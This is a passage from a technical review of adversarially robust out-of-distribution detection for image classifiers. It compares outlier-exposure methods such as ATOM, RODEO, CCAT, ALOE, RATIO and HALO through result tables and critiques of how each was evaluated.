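ATOM's FPR under the l∞ attack is 54 points lower than ACET's, but mining accounts for only 24 of those points. The version with random outliers is 30 points better than ACET, although both were trained against the same kind of attack on the same collection. The most obvious difference between them is the extra class. Mining also raises the adversarial AUC from 0.686 to 0.889. On CIFAR-100, it lowers the FPR from 70.3% to 38.7% under the l∞ attack and from 51.5% to 32.3% on natural inputs.

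The gain comes without a loss of accuracy. ATOM labelled 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.4% after normal training and 91.5% with ACET. Training with ATOM took 21 hours on one graphics card, compared with 17 for ACET and 5 for OE.

A stronger attack, with 100 steps and five restarts instead of 40 steps, raised ATOM's FPR to 26.9% on CIFAR-10 and 45.1% on CIFAR-100. Other groups got much worse results. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked OOD inputs at the same radius with only ten steps and measured an AUC of 0.447. Mirzaei and colleagues also attacked in-distribution images, which ATOM's training did not do, and measured 0.244. The OOD collections differed, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from 0.889 to 0.447, so ATOM's robustness is less certain than its own evaluation suggests.

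### Which outliers helped?

Chen and colleagues varied how many of the hardest candidates ATOM skips, but always kept a quarter of the candidates. Each cell gives the FPR at 95% TPR on natural inputs, followed by the FPR under the l∞ attack.

| Candidates kept, from hardest to easiest | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 0.07% / 7.02% | 2.24% / 36.80% | 44.38% / 68.32% |
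| 12.5–37.5% | 1.30% / 39.61% | 1.69% / 20.55% | 26.91% / 34.66% |
| 25–50% | 1.36% / 52.39% | 2.34% / 24.93% | 32.43% / 40.37% |
| 50–75% | 2.11% / 59.72% | 4.03% / 22.39% | 32.30% / 38.72% |
| 75–100% | 2.91% / 66.20% | 5.35% / 21.87% | 38.56% / 62.66% |
| Random sample | – | 2.65% / 44.31% | 51.50% / 70.33% |

For house numbers, hard outliers are clearly better, and nearly all of the benefit comes from the hardest eighth. Leaving out that eighth raises the false positive rate (FPR) under attack from 7% to 40%. Tiny Images contains few close-ups of digits, so there is little reason to leave out any outliers. The CIFAR-100 results also fit the theory, since the hardest and easiest quarters of the outliers both give poor results.

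The CIFAR-10 results don't fit nearly as well. On natural inputs, moderately hard outliers beat easy ones. Under attack, the easiest quarter does almost as well as ATOM's own selection (21.9% against 20.6%) and has a higher AUC (0.934 against 0.889). Avoiding the hardest images seems to have mattered there, but choosing harder images from the rest seems to have helped little.

A random sample draws equally from all four quarters, yet on both CIFAR datasets, networks trained on random samples do worse under attack than networks trained on any single quarter. Hardness can't easily explain this. With only one training run per network, some of the difference may be chance. The 24 points that mining seems to contribute are uncertain for the same reason.

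Chen and colleagues used 10,000 further Tiny Images, not the test collections, to choose how many images to skip. They skipped 12.5% for CIFAR-10, 50% for CIFAR-100 and none for house numbers. The CIFAR-100 choice wasn't the best on the test data, which suggests that they did not tune it to that data.

When they used ImageNet crops as outliers, keeping the hardest quarter worked best on all three datasets, which they attribute to the crops containing far fewer near-duplicates of in-distribution images. On CIFAR-10, FPR under the l∞ attack fell to 7.5% for ATOM and 17.1% for ACET, narrowing the gap between them from 54 percentage points to 10. Switching to ImageNet crops lowered ACET's FPR more than switching from ACET to ATOM did when both used the crops. However, ATOM's FPR on natural CIFAR-10 inputs rose from 1.7% to 4.1%.

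### Skipping the hardest, or only going easy on them

GOOD80, the certified network of Bitterwolf and colleagues, drops the worst-case requirement for the hardest fifth of its outliers but is still trained to be uncertain about them. If the outliers include a photograph of a dog, for example, GOOD80 still trains on it, while ATOM leaves it out for the epoch.

The methods also rank the images differently. GOOD80 ranks each batch by the proved worst case, so an image can count as hard because its bound is loose. ATOM ranks a much larger set by the scores of the unaltered images. GOOD80 also keeps all the easy outliers, whereas ATOM discards more than half of its candidates for being too easy.

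Despite these differences, both methods needed to exempt some outliers to work well on CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images, and both got their best results under attack on house numbers without exempting any. This supports the explanation that the trouble comes from outlier sets that include pictures of the classes.

Neither rule can detect such pictures, however. An image with a low outlier score may show a real CIFAR-10 truck, or a pickup truck that the network has not yet learned to reject. ATOM skips both, but it draws new candidates and recomputes the scores every epoch, so an image it skips early on may return later.

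### Generating images at the boundary

Lee and colleagues avoided the need for a collection by generating outliers. They started from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that estimates the probability D(x) that an image x is real. An ordinary generator learns to produce images that the discriminator takes for real ones. Lee and colleagues gave theirs a second aim, so that it minimises

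log(1 − D(x)) + β · KL(uniform ‖ p(x))

The KL term is the OE loss minus a constant, and it is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability. An image with a low total therefore looks roughly like the training data without clearly belonging to any class. Training alternates between the discriminator, the generator and the classifier. The classifier learns to label real images and to give low confidence on generated ones.

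In a test with two clusters of points, the ordinary GAN produced points inside the clusters and the modified one produced points around their edges. On handwritten digits, the modified GAN's images looked less like digits than the ordinary GAN's, but some still resembled digits.

Lee and colleagues' generator is trained to produce images on which the classifier is already uncertain, whereas ACET searches for images on which the classifier is wrongly confident. The generator and classifier are therefore trained to lower the same loss term. This training doesn't reward the generator for exposing the classifier's mistakes, so the generator is unlikely to improve robustness. Lee and colleagues tested only unaltered images.

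The method helped on those. It lowered the false positive rate on LSUN scenes, measured at a 95% true positive rate, from 53.7% to 1.1% for a house-number classifier and from 86.0% to 60.9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Training on images from an ordinary GAN often helped too, but always by less.

Researchers trained a small house-number classifier with different outliers and found that real photographs improved detection more than synthetic noise did. They took this as support for using outliers close to the data, although photographs and noise also differ in variety, which could also explain the result.

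Their generated images also beat real ones, but the real outliers for CIFAR-10 were house numbers, which are a poor choice. Hendrycks and colleagues later made a fairer comparison and found that Tiny Images improved detection far more than images from such a generator did.

### RODEO and the case for near, varied and distinct outliers

Mirzaei and colleagues, who had better generators, argue that outliers for adversarial training should be diverse, close to the in-distribution data, and conceptually distinct from it. They first replaced the Tiny ImageNet outliers in two existing defences, ALOE and ATD, with house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise, and changed nothing else. CIFAR-10 detectors became notably worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images, especially under attack. This is among the most direct evidence that the choice of outliers affects robustness. However, the replacements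 are both less varied than Tiny ImageNet and further from CIFAR-10, so the test doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

Their own method, RODEO, makes outliers by turning training images into pictures of something related:

1. Look up words whose meanings are close to the class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and drop those that are too close. Add descriptions of faulty versions, such as "broken screw".
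2. Add noise to a training image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by gradual noise removal. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, steers the result towards one of the new descriptions.
3. Discard the result if CLIP finds it too similar to the original class name.
4. Train a classifier with an extra outlier class, attacking both the training images and the generated outliers with ten PGD steps.

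The amount of noise in the second step varies at random between 30% and 60% of the full process. This adds variety because the result keeps most of the original picture when there is little noise but can differ greatly when there is more.

The threshold in the third step is the average similarity between ImageNet pictures and labels that don't apply to them. Many pictures that don't show a class must score above that average, so the filter probably discards some good nearby outliers along with the bad ones.

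Mirzaei and colleagues compared RODEO's outliers with other outliers, using the same training procedure for each. They treated each class of a dataset in turn as in-distribution and the remaining classes as OOD, then averaged the results. The attack alters both in-distribution and OOD images, using 1,000 steps, ten random starts, and a radius of 8/255 for the first three datasets in the table and 2/255 for the others. Dream-OOD generates images with Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model. Each cell shows the AUC before and after the attack.

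| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Clothing | Industrial products | Head CT scans | Covid-19 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.644 → 0.152 | 0.601 → 0.116 | 0.627 → 0.150 | 0.419 → 0.000 | 0.590 → 0.005 | 0.407 → 0.000 |
| ImageNet | 0.873 → 0.693 | 0.900 → 0.428 | 0.930 → 0.820 | 0.646 → 0.000 | 0.618 → 0.013 | 0.627 → 0.234 |
| ImageNet blended with training images | 0.594 → 0.308 | 0.596 → 0.017 | 0.742 → 0.478 | 0.585 → 0.005 | 0.544 → 0.206 | 0.692 → 0.502 |
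| Dream-OOD | 0.582 → 0.247 | 0.805 → 0.514 | 0.668 → 0.459 | 0.550 → 0.127 | 0.699 → 0.012 | 0.441 → 0.001 |
| RODEO | 0.874 → 0.702 | 0.994 → 0.946 | 0.956 → 0.872 | 0.615 → 0.149 | 0.873 → 0.686 | 0.796 → 0.583 |

Classifiers trained with noise as outliers fail under attack on every dataset. RODEO's purpose-made outliers and ordinary ImageNet pictures are practically tied on CIFAR-10, at 0.702 and 0.693, but RODEO is far ahead on digits and medical images. Photograph classifiers can already use ImageNet, so purpose-made outliers seem most valuable when no existing collection resembles the in-distribution data.

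RODEO also did better in a test with several in-distribution classes. With all of CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, its average AUC under attack was 0.695, compared with 0.691 for ATD, which uses Tiny ImageNet pictures as outliers. With CIFAR-100, the averages were 0.647 for RODEO and 0.548 for ATD. However, the two methods differ in more than their outliers.

Purpose-made outliers are not always better than random ones. On CIFAR-10, Dream-OOD does much worse than random ImageNet pictures. Mirzaei and colleagues explain such differences with a measure that combines closeness and diversity, but on CIFAR-10 the blended images score slightly higher (3.34) than plain ImageNet (3.21), even though training on them gives less than half the AUC under attack. The measure leaves out the third requirement. A blend of a dog and some other picture still partly shows a dog, so training on it as an outlier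 conflicts with learning to recognise dogs.

### Moving generated outliers with one gradient step

In 2025, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier combined generated outliers with a simple attack in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*. Their method shares an abbreviation with *AOE*, the 2026 paper on softened targets, but the two are unrelated. It uses the energy of an input, which is low when the class scores are high:

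E(x) = −log(exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)))

Ordinary classifiers tend to give in-distribution images lower energy than OOD inputs, so energy can replace confidence as a detection score. Botschen and colleagues generated about 10,000 outliers with a GAN trained only on the in-distribution data, using unusually large random inputs so that the images came out unrealistic. During ten epochs of fine-tuning, they moved each outlier one step towards lower energy and applied the OE loss to the result:

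x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇E(x))

The step changes every pixel value by ε = 0.5, but the paper doesn't give the pixel scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the shift is about sixteen times as large as 8/255, which would fit how heavily distorted the outliers look.

The attack can lower the energy in ways that the OE loss does not correct. For example, if a two-class network's scores rise from 0 and 0 to 5 and 5, the energy falls from −0.69 to −5.69, but the confidence stays at 0.5 and the loss doesn't change.

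Botschen and colleagues also trained with random Gaussian noise instead of the gradient step. The table gives the average AUC over eight collections of unaltered OOD inputs, two of which are noise.

| Training | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, confidence | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.894 | 0.869 | 0.792 | 0.818 |
| OE, generated outliers | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.817 | 0.844 |
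| OE, generated outliers with random noise | 0.947 | 0.966 | 0.845 | 0.911 |
| OE, generated outliers with gradient step | 0.951 | 0.968 | 0.861 | 0.937 |

The gradient step always does best, but random noise gives most of the improvement when energy is the score. On CIFAR-10, noise raises the AUC from 0.938 to 0.966, and the gradient step adds only 0.002 more, compared with 0.026 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy hardly changes from plain OE, falling from 94.5% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100.

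The evidence on robustness is much weaker. Botschen and colleagues attacked only OOD inputs, using a single gradient step that raises the OE loss rather than targeting the energy score their detector used. Their method stayed above chance at every radius up to 1, but even plain OE fell below chance only at radii above 0.75, and only on some collections. In the 2020 tests, a stronger attack defeated OE at a radius of 0.01, so withstanding the weaker attack is little evidence that a method is robust. Botschen and colleagues also found that training against PGD gave worse results than training against a single step, but they don't report a PGD attack at test time.

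### When nearby outliers do harm

Searching for hard outliers also finds mislabelled ones. Suppose 1% of ATOM's 400,000 candidates show a CIFAR-10 class, and the network gives all 4,000 of them low outlier scores. A random sample of 100,000 would contain about 1,000 of them, while the hardest 100,000 would contain all 4,000, four times as many. The attack then increases the harm from this contamination by moving those pictures further towards the classes they already show.

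Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that contamination is a real problem, because the hardest quarter of Tiny Images was a poor choice of outliers while the hardest quarter of ImageNet crops was the best choice. This supports cleaning the outliers more than it supports avoiding those similar to CIFAR-10 images. Skipping the hardest images and filtering with CLIP are both crude ways to clean them, since they also remove the legitimate outliers that a detector would learn most from.

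Training on nearby outliers can also teach a detector to recognize only one kind of outlier. In an extreme case of narrow outliers, Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the outliers. Its false positive rate fell from 86.3% to 0.2% on other house numbers but rose from 86.0% to 89.5% on LSUN scenes.

ATOM's outliers were far more varied, but its average still combines very different results. Under the l∞ attack, its CIFAR-10 detector accepted 0.4% of small crops from LSUN photographs and 52.8% of whole LSUN photographs shrunk to the same size. The two sets differ only in how Chen and colleagues reduced the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. Tiny Images also consists of shrunken photographs, so one might have expected the opposite result.

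Some of RODEO's advantage may come from training on outliers that resemble the test's OOD inputs. The words closest in meaning to a digit's name are likely to include the names of other digits, and the other digits are the OOD inputs in the MNIST test. This would help explain RODEO's AUC of 0.946 under attack. The advantage would be fair only if the novel inputs a detector receives in use are related to its classes.

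In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection, that collected outliers often fail to represent the OOD inputs a classifier meets later. They instead mix the internal features of two training images from different classes, say 60% cat and 40% truck, and train a separate part of the network to give these mixtures shorter feature vectors than real images. This method needs no outlier images and targets OOD inputs that resemble the known classes. But it assumes that new kinds of input lie between those classes, and a mixture of features may not correspond to any image an attacker could produce.

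Distant inputs matter too, because an attacker can choose any starting input. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Mirzaei and colleagues started their attacks from noise in their main tests of OOD detection. Their results therefore don't show whether a detector trained on carefully chosen nearby outliers also withstands attacks that start far from those outliers.

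## What happens when perturbed copies of ordinary images serve as outliers?

All the outliers discussed so far were meant to belong to none of the classifier's classes, but a slightly perturbed photograph of a frog still shows a frog. A classifier can sensibly either keep the label "frog" with high confidence, which is the aim of ordinary adversarial training, or report low confidence so that the detector rejects the picture. Training it to report low confidence means using the perturbed photograph as an outlier.

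Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) prove in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that the first aim can conflict with accuracy, using a problem with only two inputs, 0 and ε. The inputs belong to different classes, and an attack of radius ε can move each onto the other. Suppose 80% of the data lie at 0 and 20% at ε. If perturbed copies keep their original labels, ε appears in training with the wrong label four times as often as with the right one, so the best classifier gets ε wrong and has an error of 20%. If the target for perturbed copies is instead uniform over the two classes, the best classifier labels both points correctly, but its confidence is only 0.9 at 0 and 0.6 at ε.

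A classifier cannot both label a perturbed image correctly and reject it, but it can aim for correct labels at small perturbations and rejection at larger ones. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) give a construction that does this in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. Suppose every image lies at least 0.75ε from the boundary between two classes, and the classifier rejects everything within 0.25ε of that boundary. A perturbation of up to 0.5ε then never moves an image into the rejection zone, so its label stays correct. A perturbation of ε can move an image at most 0.25ε past the boundary, where the classifier rejects it.

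### A side effect of training on noise

ACET with noise seeds also improves the detection of perturbed test images, which it never trained on. The AUC for separating them from unaltered images rose from nearly zero to 0.778 on house numbers and 0.512 on CIFAR-10, from 0.358 to 0.692 on MNIST, and from 0.010 to 0.267 on CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues found this somewhat unexpected, because perturbed images stay close to the originals while the training noise is far from them. The effect is too weak to serve as a defence. At the threshold that accepts 95% of unaltered images, the ACET networks accepted 28% of the perturbed house numbers, 59% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images and 97.5% of the perturbed CIFAR-100 images.

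It is also unclear whether the attack was aimed at the detector. Hein and colleagues state that their attack on noise maximises confidence, but for the attack on test images they give only the radius, the step size and the number of steps (80). The usual attack on labelled images raises the loss on the correct class, which does not always raise confidence. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 and the other nine 0.111 each. The loss is 6.9, but the confidence is only 0.11, so the detector rejects the image. If the correct class has 0.005 and one wrong class has 0.99, the loss is only 5.3, but the detector accepts the image. Maximising the loss therefore favours the first result, although only the second gets past the detector. The AUC of 0.778 is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about the detector.

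Later results show that ACET can also help a network keep the right label. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained ACET with photographs as seeds and measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that keep their correct label under attack. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, ACET reached 52.3%, while normal training and OE both reached 0.0%. On house numbers, ACET reached only 28.8%. Augustin et al. suggest that training around outliers teaches a network to ignore spurious features, and that it then ignores them in ordinary images too.

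### Confidence that falls with distance

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), the method of Stutz and colleagues, deliberately turns perturbed images into outliers. For a perturbation δ of an image with label y, the target probabilities are

target for class y: λ + (1 − λ)/K

target for every other class: (1 − λ)/K

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰

With ten classes, the target probability for the correct class is 1 for the unaltered image, 0.64 at 5% of the radius, 0.41 at 10%, 0.20 at 20%, and about 0.10 from half the radius on. At the full radius, λ is 0 and the loss equals the OE loss with the perturbed image as the outlier.

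Half of each batch is left unaltered, and a 40-step PGD attack perturbs the other half to maximise the highest probability given to any wrong class. The attack undoes any step that does not increase this probability, then reduces the step size. Stutz and colleagues expected the network to extend its low confidence beyond the training ball, since a uniform prediction makes sense almost anywhere, unlike a confident prediction of a class such as "frog".

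They tested this with seven kinds of attack and up to 50 restarts, counting the worst result for each image. The detector's threshold accepted 99% of correctly classified, unaltered images. The table compares CCAT with adversarial training in which half the images were unaltered. The first six rows give an error rate. It covers test images with at least one permitted version above the threshold, and is the share of those images that have a misclassified version above it. The last row gives the share of attacked noise images that the detector accepts. Each cell shows adversarial training first and CCAT second.

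| Attack | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, training radius (0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for the others) | 1.7% / 7.4% | 56.0% / 39.1% | 62.7% / 68.4% |
| l∞, larger radius (0.4; 0.06) | 100.0% / 11.9% | 88.4% / 53.1% | 93.7% / 92.4% |
| Euclidean (radius 3; 2) | 81.5% / 0.3% | 99.4% / 29.0% | 98.4% / 52.2% |
| l1, the sum of all changes (18; 24) | 24.6% / 1.8% | 99.5% / 31.7% | 98.4% / 58.8% |
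| l0, a limited number of pixels (15; 10) | 23.9% / 14.8% | 73.6% / 3.5% | 74.4% / 23.0% |
| Any change to a border of 2 or 3 pixels | 73.7% / 0.2% | 33.6% / 3.7% | 78.7% / 66.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% / 0.0% | 86.3% / 0.0% | 75.0% / 0.0% |

CCAT was trained only on the attack in the first row, where it isn't consistently better than adversarial training. It does better in the other rows, but on CIFAR-10 this advantage disappears when the l∞ radius doubles. In the last row, training on perturbed photographs and digits gave low confidence around noise, the reverse of ACET's side effect. But the radius for the two colour datasets was only 0.03, a tenth of what Hein and colleagues used. The main tests also contain no photographs from other datasets, so they don't measure how well CCAT detects those.

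CCAT reduces accuracy less than adversarial training does. Its error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, compared with 8.3% for normal training and 16.6% for adversarial training. After rejection, CCAT's error was 6.7%, lower than the normally trained network's 7.4%.

On house numbers, the best single attack run against CCAT gave an error of 23.6%, while combining all 84 runs gave 39.1%. For adversarial training, the two figures were closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%. The wider gap for CCAT suggests that different attacks exposed different weaknesses, so there are probably others that the evaluation missed.

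### Stronger attacks and tiny perturbations

In 2023, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues tested CCAT with a larger set of attacks adapted to each defence, all within l∞ balls. They report that these attacks are stronger than the PGD attack used in the original evaluation. They count an image as an error if the classifier mislabels or rejects the unaltered version, or if it mislabels a perturbed version that the detector accepts. The last column also counts an image as an error if the detector rejects a version perturbed by at most 5% of the radius.

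| Dataset and radius | Adversarial training | CCAT | CCAT, small perturbations must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4% | 16.8% | 92.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100.0% | 24.5% | 99.4% |
| House numbers, 8/255 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 100.0% |
| House numbers, 16/255 | 88.2% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.5% | 91.2% | 100.0% |

CCAT keeps its advantage at the larger radius on MNIST but not on house numbers, where its error was 53.1% in 2019 and 94.5% in 2023. The error measures differ, but not by enough to explain the increase. The 2023 threshold is stricter, accepting 95% of correctly classified images. This makes attacks less likely to succeed and adds only about five points of error from rejected clean images. Chen and colleagues did not test the other norms, so CCAT's lead there is untested against the stronger attacks.

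The last column follows almost directly from CCAT's target. In the 2019 tests, the threshold for house numbers was about 0.6, and the target for the correct class drops below 0.6 at 5.7% of the radius. For a radius of 0.03, that is 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step. An attacker can therefore make the classifier reject practically any image with an invisible change. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a human to step in. Adversarial training does not have this problem, since its error rose by at most 0.1 points when it was required to accept small perturbations.

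Their own method starts from an adversarially trained network and rejects an image if a short PGD search around it changes the label. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255, its error was 43.3%, whether or not it had to accept perturbations within 10% of that radius. A classifier can therefore reject some attacks without training on perturbed images as outliers.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) identifies another weakness in CCAT. Training calibrates the probability of the true class, but the detector uses the highest probability for any class. This would make no difference if the network matched its targets perfectly, but the two probabilities can differ on misclassified images, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

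### Keeping the label on one side, lowering confidence on the other

Other methods perturb both ordinary images and outliers but give them opposite targets. ALOE, which Chen and colleagues (an overlapping group) proposed in 2020, minimises

average of max over δ of −log p_y(x + δ) + 0.5 · average of max over δ′ of L_out(z + δ′)

Here x is an ordinary image, z is an outlier, and L_out is the Outlier Exposure (OE) loss. A perturbed image of a frog keeps the target "frog", and only perturbed outliers get a uniform target. The outliers came from Tiny Images, and the l∞ radius was 1/255 in both training and testing. The table shows the average AUC over six out-of-distribution (OOD) collections, before and after a ten-step attack on both the ordinary and the OOD images.

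| Training | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.985 → 0.733 | 0.916 → 0.103 | 0.719 → 0.024 |
| OE | 0.999 → 0.961 | 0.985 → 0.251 | 0.877 → 0.029 |
| Attacked ordinary images, no outliers | 0.987 → 0.948 | 0.872 → 0.667 | 0.718 → 0.413 |
| Attacked ordinary images, unaltered outliers | 0.999 → 0.984 | 0.978 → 0.784 | 0.846 → 0.538 |
| ALOE | 0.998 → 0.990 | 0.983 → 0.913 | 0.837 → 0.612 |

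On CIFAR-10, adding unaltered outliers to adversarial training raised the AUC under attack by 0.117, and attacking those outliers during training, as ALOE does, raised it by another 0.129. ALOE barely changed accuracy on unaltered images. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of attacked in-distribution images, it still accepted 54% of attacked out-of-distribution inputs on CIFAR-10 and 92% on CIFAR-100.

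Chen and colleagues argue that an ordinary image with a small perturbation should count as in-distribution. As support, they report that when they attacked only the classifier, the detectors rejected few of the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, the detectors rejected 8.9% with ALOE and 12.2% with OE, compared with about 5% of unaltered images. These low rates show that the detectors usually miss such perturbations, but they don't establish that accepting the perturbed images is correct.

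RATIO, the method of Augustin and colleagues, has the same objective but uses Euclidean balls, with separate radii for outliers and ordinary images. For CIFAR-10, the radius was 1.0 for outliers from Tiny Images and 0.25 or 0.5 for ordinary images. The table gives accuracy, robust accuracy at a distance of 0.5, and the average AUC before and after an attack that changes OOD inputs by up to 1.0. A Euclidean ball of radius 1.0 around an input contains the l∞ ball of radius 0.01.

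| CIFAR-10 training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 → 0.016 |
| OE | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.965 → 0.087 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 → 0.819 |
| Adversarial training, 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 0.927 → 0.420 |
| Adversarial training, 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.889 → 0.574 |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 → 0.843 |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 0.956 → 0.836 |

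The outliers also make classification more robust. At a training radius of 0.25, they raised robust accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5% and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. Augustin and colleagues attribute the gain to the additional images, since both terms of the objective require the output to stay constant throughout a ball around each image. On house numbers the gain was smaller, from 63.0% to 64.8%, perhaps because Tiny Images look so little like digits. On CIFAR-100, RATIO raised robust accuracy from 37.3% to 42.4% and the AUC under attack from 0.248 to 0.545, but its clean accuracy was 74.4%, seven points below normal training.

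Perturbing the ordinary images also seems to make training more reliable. Augustin and colleagues could not train a robust ACET detector with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, because the attack seemed to stop working partway through training. They used a smaller network for CIFAR-10 and gave up on ACET for CIFAR-100. RATIO had no such failures. This may be the most useful result for anyone choosing a method, because ACET with photographs was erratic in other experiments.

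### HALO

*HALO*, by Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), separates two demands that ALOE combines. ALOE requires the right answer at the worst point in the ball. HALO requires the right answer at the image itself and, in a separate term, similar answers throughout the ball:

ordinary image: −log p_y(x) + 3 · max over δ of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) + 0.5 · helper

outlier: KL(p(z), uniform) + 3 · max over δ of KL(p(z), p(z + δ))

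KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The outlier loss has a weight of 2. The helper term moves the image twice as far, to x + 2δ, and trains towards the label that a normally trained network gives to x + δ. If that network classifies the perturbed frog as a cat, HALO learns "cat" for the more heavily perturbed version. This limits the region around each image where the answer must stay constant, since too wide a region would reduce accuracy. CCAT does the opposite and trains the classifier to be uncertain at such distances.

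The comparison below used CIFAR-10, TIN-597 outliers and PGD with 40 steps at 8/255. The figures are AUCs averaged over six OOD collections. "Adversarial training" means TRADES, which uses the first two terms of HALO's loss on ordinary images and trains without outliers. ATD, which has a separate discriminator, also appeared in the earlier comparison of one-sided and two-sided attacks.

| Method | No attack | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
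|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| Adversarial training | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

Adversarial training without outliers withstands the attack on both sides better than ALOE does, although at a radius of 1/255 ALOE did far better than a similar network without outliers. The reversal may be due to the larger radius or to the way TRADES separates accuracy from stability. Either way, adding attacked outliers does not guarantee better detection under attack. HALO improves on adversarial training in every column, but it adds both outliers and the helper term, so the table does not show how much the outliers contribute.

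Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained a small network on points in a plane, with two classes and two groups of outliers. Training against attacks on just the classes or just the outliers left the other vulnerable, and only training against both kinds of attack protected both. On real images the separation is less strict. Adversarial training, which uses no outliers, scores 0.605 when the attack alters OOD inputs, while OE scores 0.010. Training against attacks on outliers does not similarly protect ordinary images here, as ATOM, which attacks only outliers in training, scores 0.095 when the attack alters ordinary images.

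HALO's lead over ATD depends on the data. ATD did better only on MNIST digits. Without them, the AUC when both in-distribution and OOD images were attacked was 0.588 for HALO and 0.396 for ATD. When both methods also trained on extra images that a classifier had labelled automatically, the average AUC over all six OOD collections was 0.608 for HALO and 0.591 for ATD. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, no method exceeded an AUC of 0.5 when both kinds of image were attacked. Increasing the weight of the outliers improved HALO's detection in every setting but slightly lowered its accuracy and robust accuracy.

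### The effect on ordinary detection

Adversarial training without outliers tends to worsen OOD detection on unaltered images. It lowered the AUC from 0.916 to 0.872 in the ALOE experiments and from 0.942 to 0.889 in the RATIO experiments at a radius of 0.5. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) examined the effect of training on detection more broadly. It tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training recipes, none of them designed for OOD detection.

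Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe (a rank correlation of 0.38), and the improvement was steep for detectors based on confidence. Most of the networks in this range were adversarially trained and had lower accuracy and smaller gaps between class scores. Above 76.2%, detection declined slightly as accuracy increased. Lyons Keenan and colleagues had justified HALO's helper term by the link between accuracy and detection. The results of Krumpl and colleagues support that link for adversarially trained networks but not for training recipes in general. Krumpl and colleagues did not attack the inputs or train on outliers, so their study cannot show how much training on outliers offsets the loss in detection from adversarial training. In the RATIO experiments, it more than offset the loss, raising the AUC from 0.889 to 0.956.

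### Perturbed patient records

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to medical measurements. An anomaly detector screens records such as blood glucose readings before they reach a network that predicts a patient's condition. ROAST simulates attacks on each patient's records, groups patients by how much the attacks affect the predictions, and trains the detector only on the less affected group. It also adds perturbed records from those patients to the training data.

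Elnawawy and colleagues call this outlier exposure, but in standard outlier exposure (OE) the outliers show the model what it should not accept. Here, the perturbed records widen the range of records the detector treats as normal, which would otherwise become too narrow after the selection of patients. The training is unsupervised, so no label or target marks the perturbed records as abnormal.

Compared with training on all patients, ROAST raised recall (the share of attacks detected) by an average of 16.2% for attacks without access to the prediction network's gradients and 3.93% for attacks with access. It largely preserved precision, except with a nearest-neighbour detector. These gains combine the effects of selecting patients and adding perturbed records. The attacker also knows nothing about the detector and doesn't try to evade it, which makes this a much easier test than the attacks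 on CCAT or HALO.

### Lower confidence on ordinary images

Training for low confidence on outliers can also lower confidence on the images that the classifier should recognise. In the 2020 CIFAR-10 comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, mean confidence on those images was 95.1% with normal training, 85.1% with OE and 71.8% with ACET. Some of this drop is useful, because mean confidence should match accuracy and the normally trained network was overconfident by about five points. But the OE network was underconfident by about six points, and the ACET network by more than seventeen.

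Attacking outliers does not always have this effect. When Hein and colleagues used noise as seeds, ACET left mean confidence on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged and lowered it on CIFAR-100 only from 0.751 to 0.728. The large drop in 2020 occurred when the seeds were photographs, some of which showed the classifier's own classes. Perturbed copies of ordinary images overlap with those classes by design, and in the two-input example they lowered the confidence at the rarer point to 0.6.

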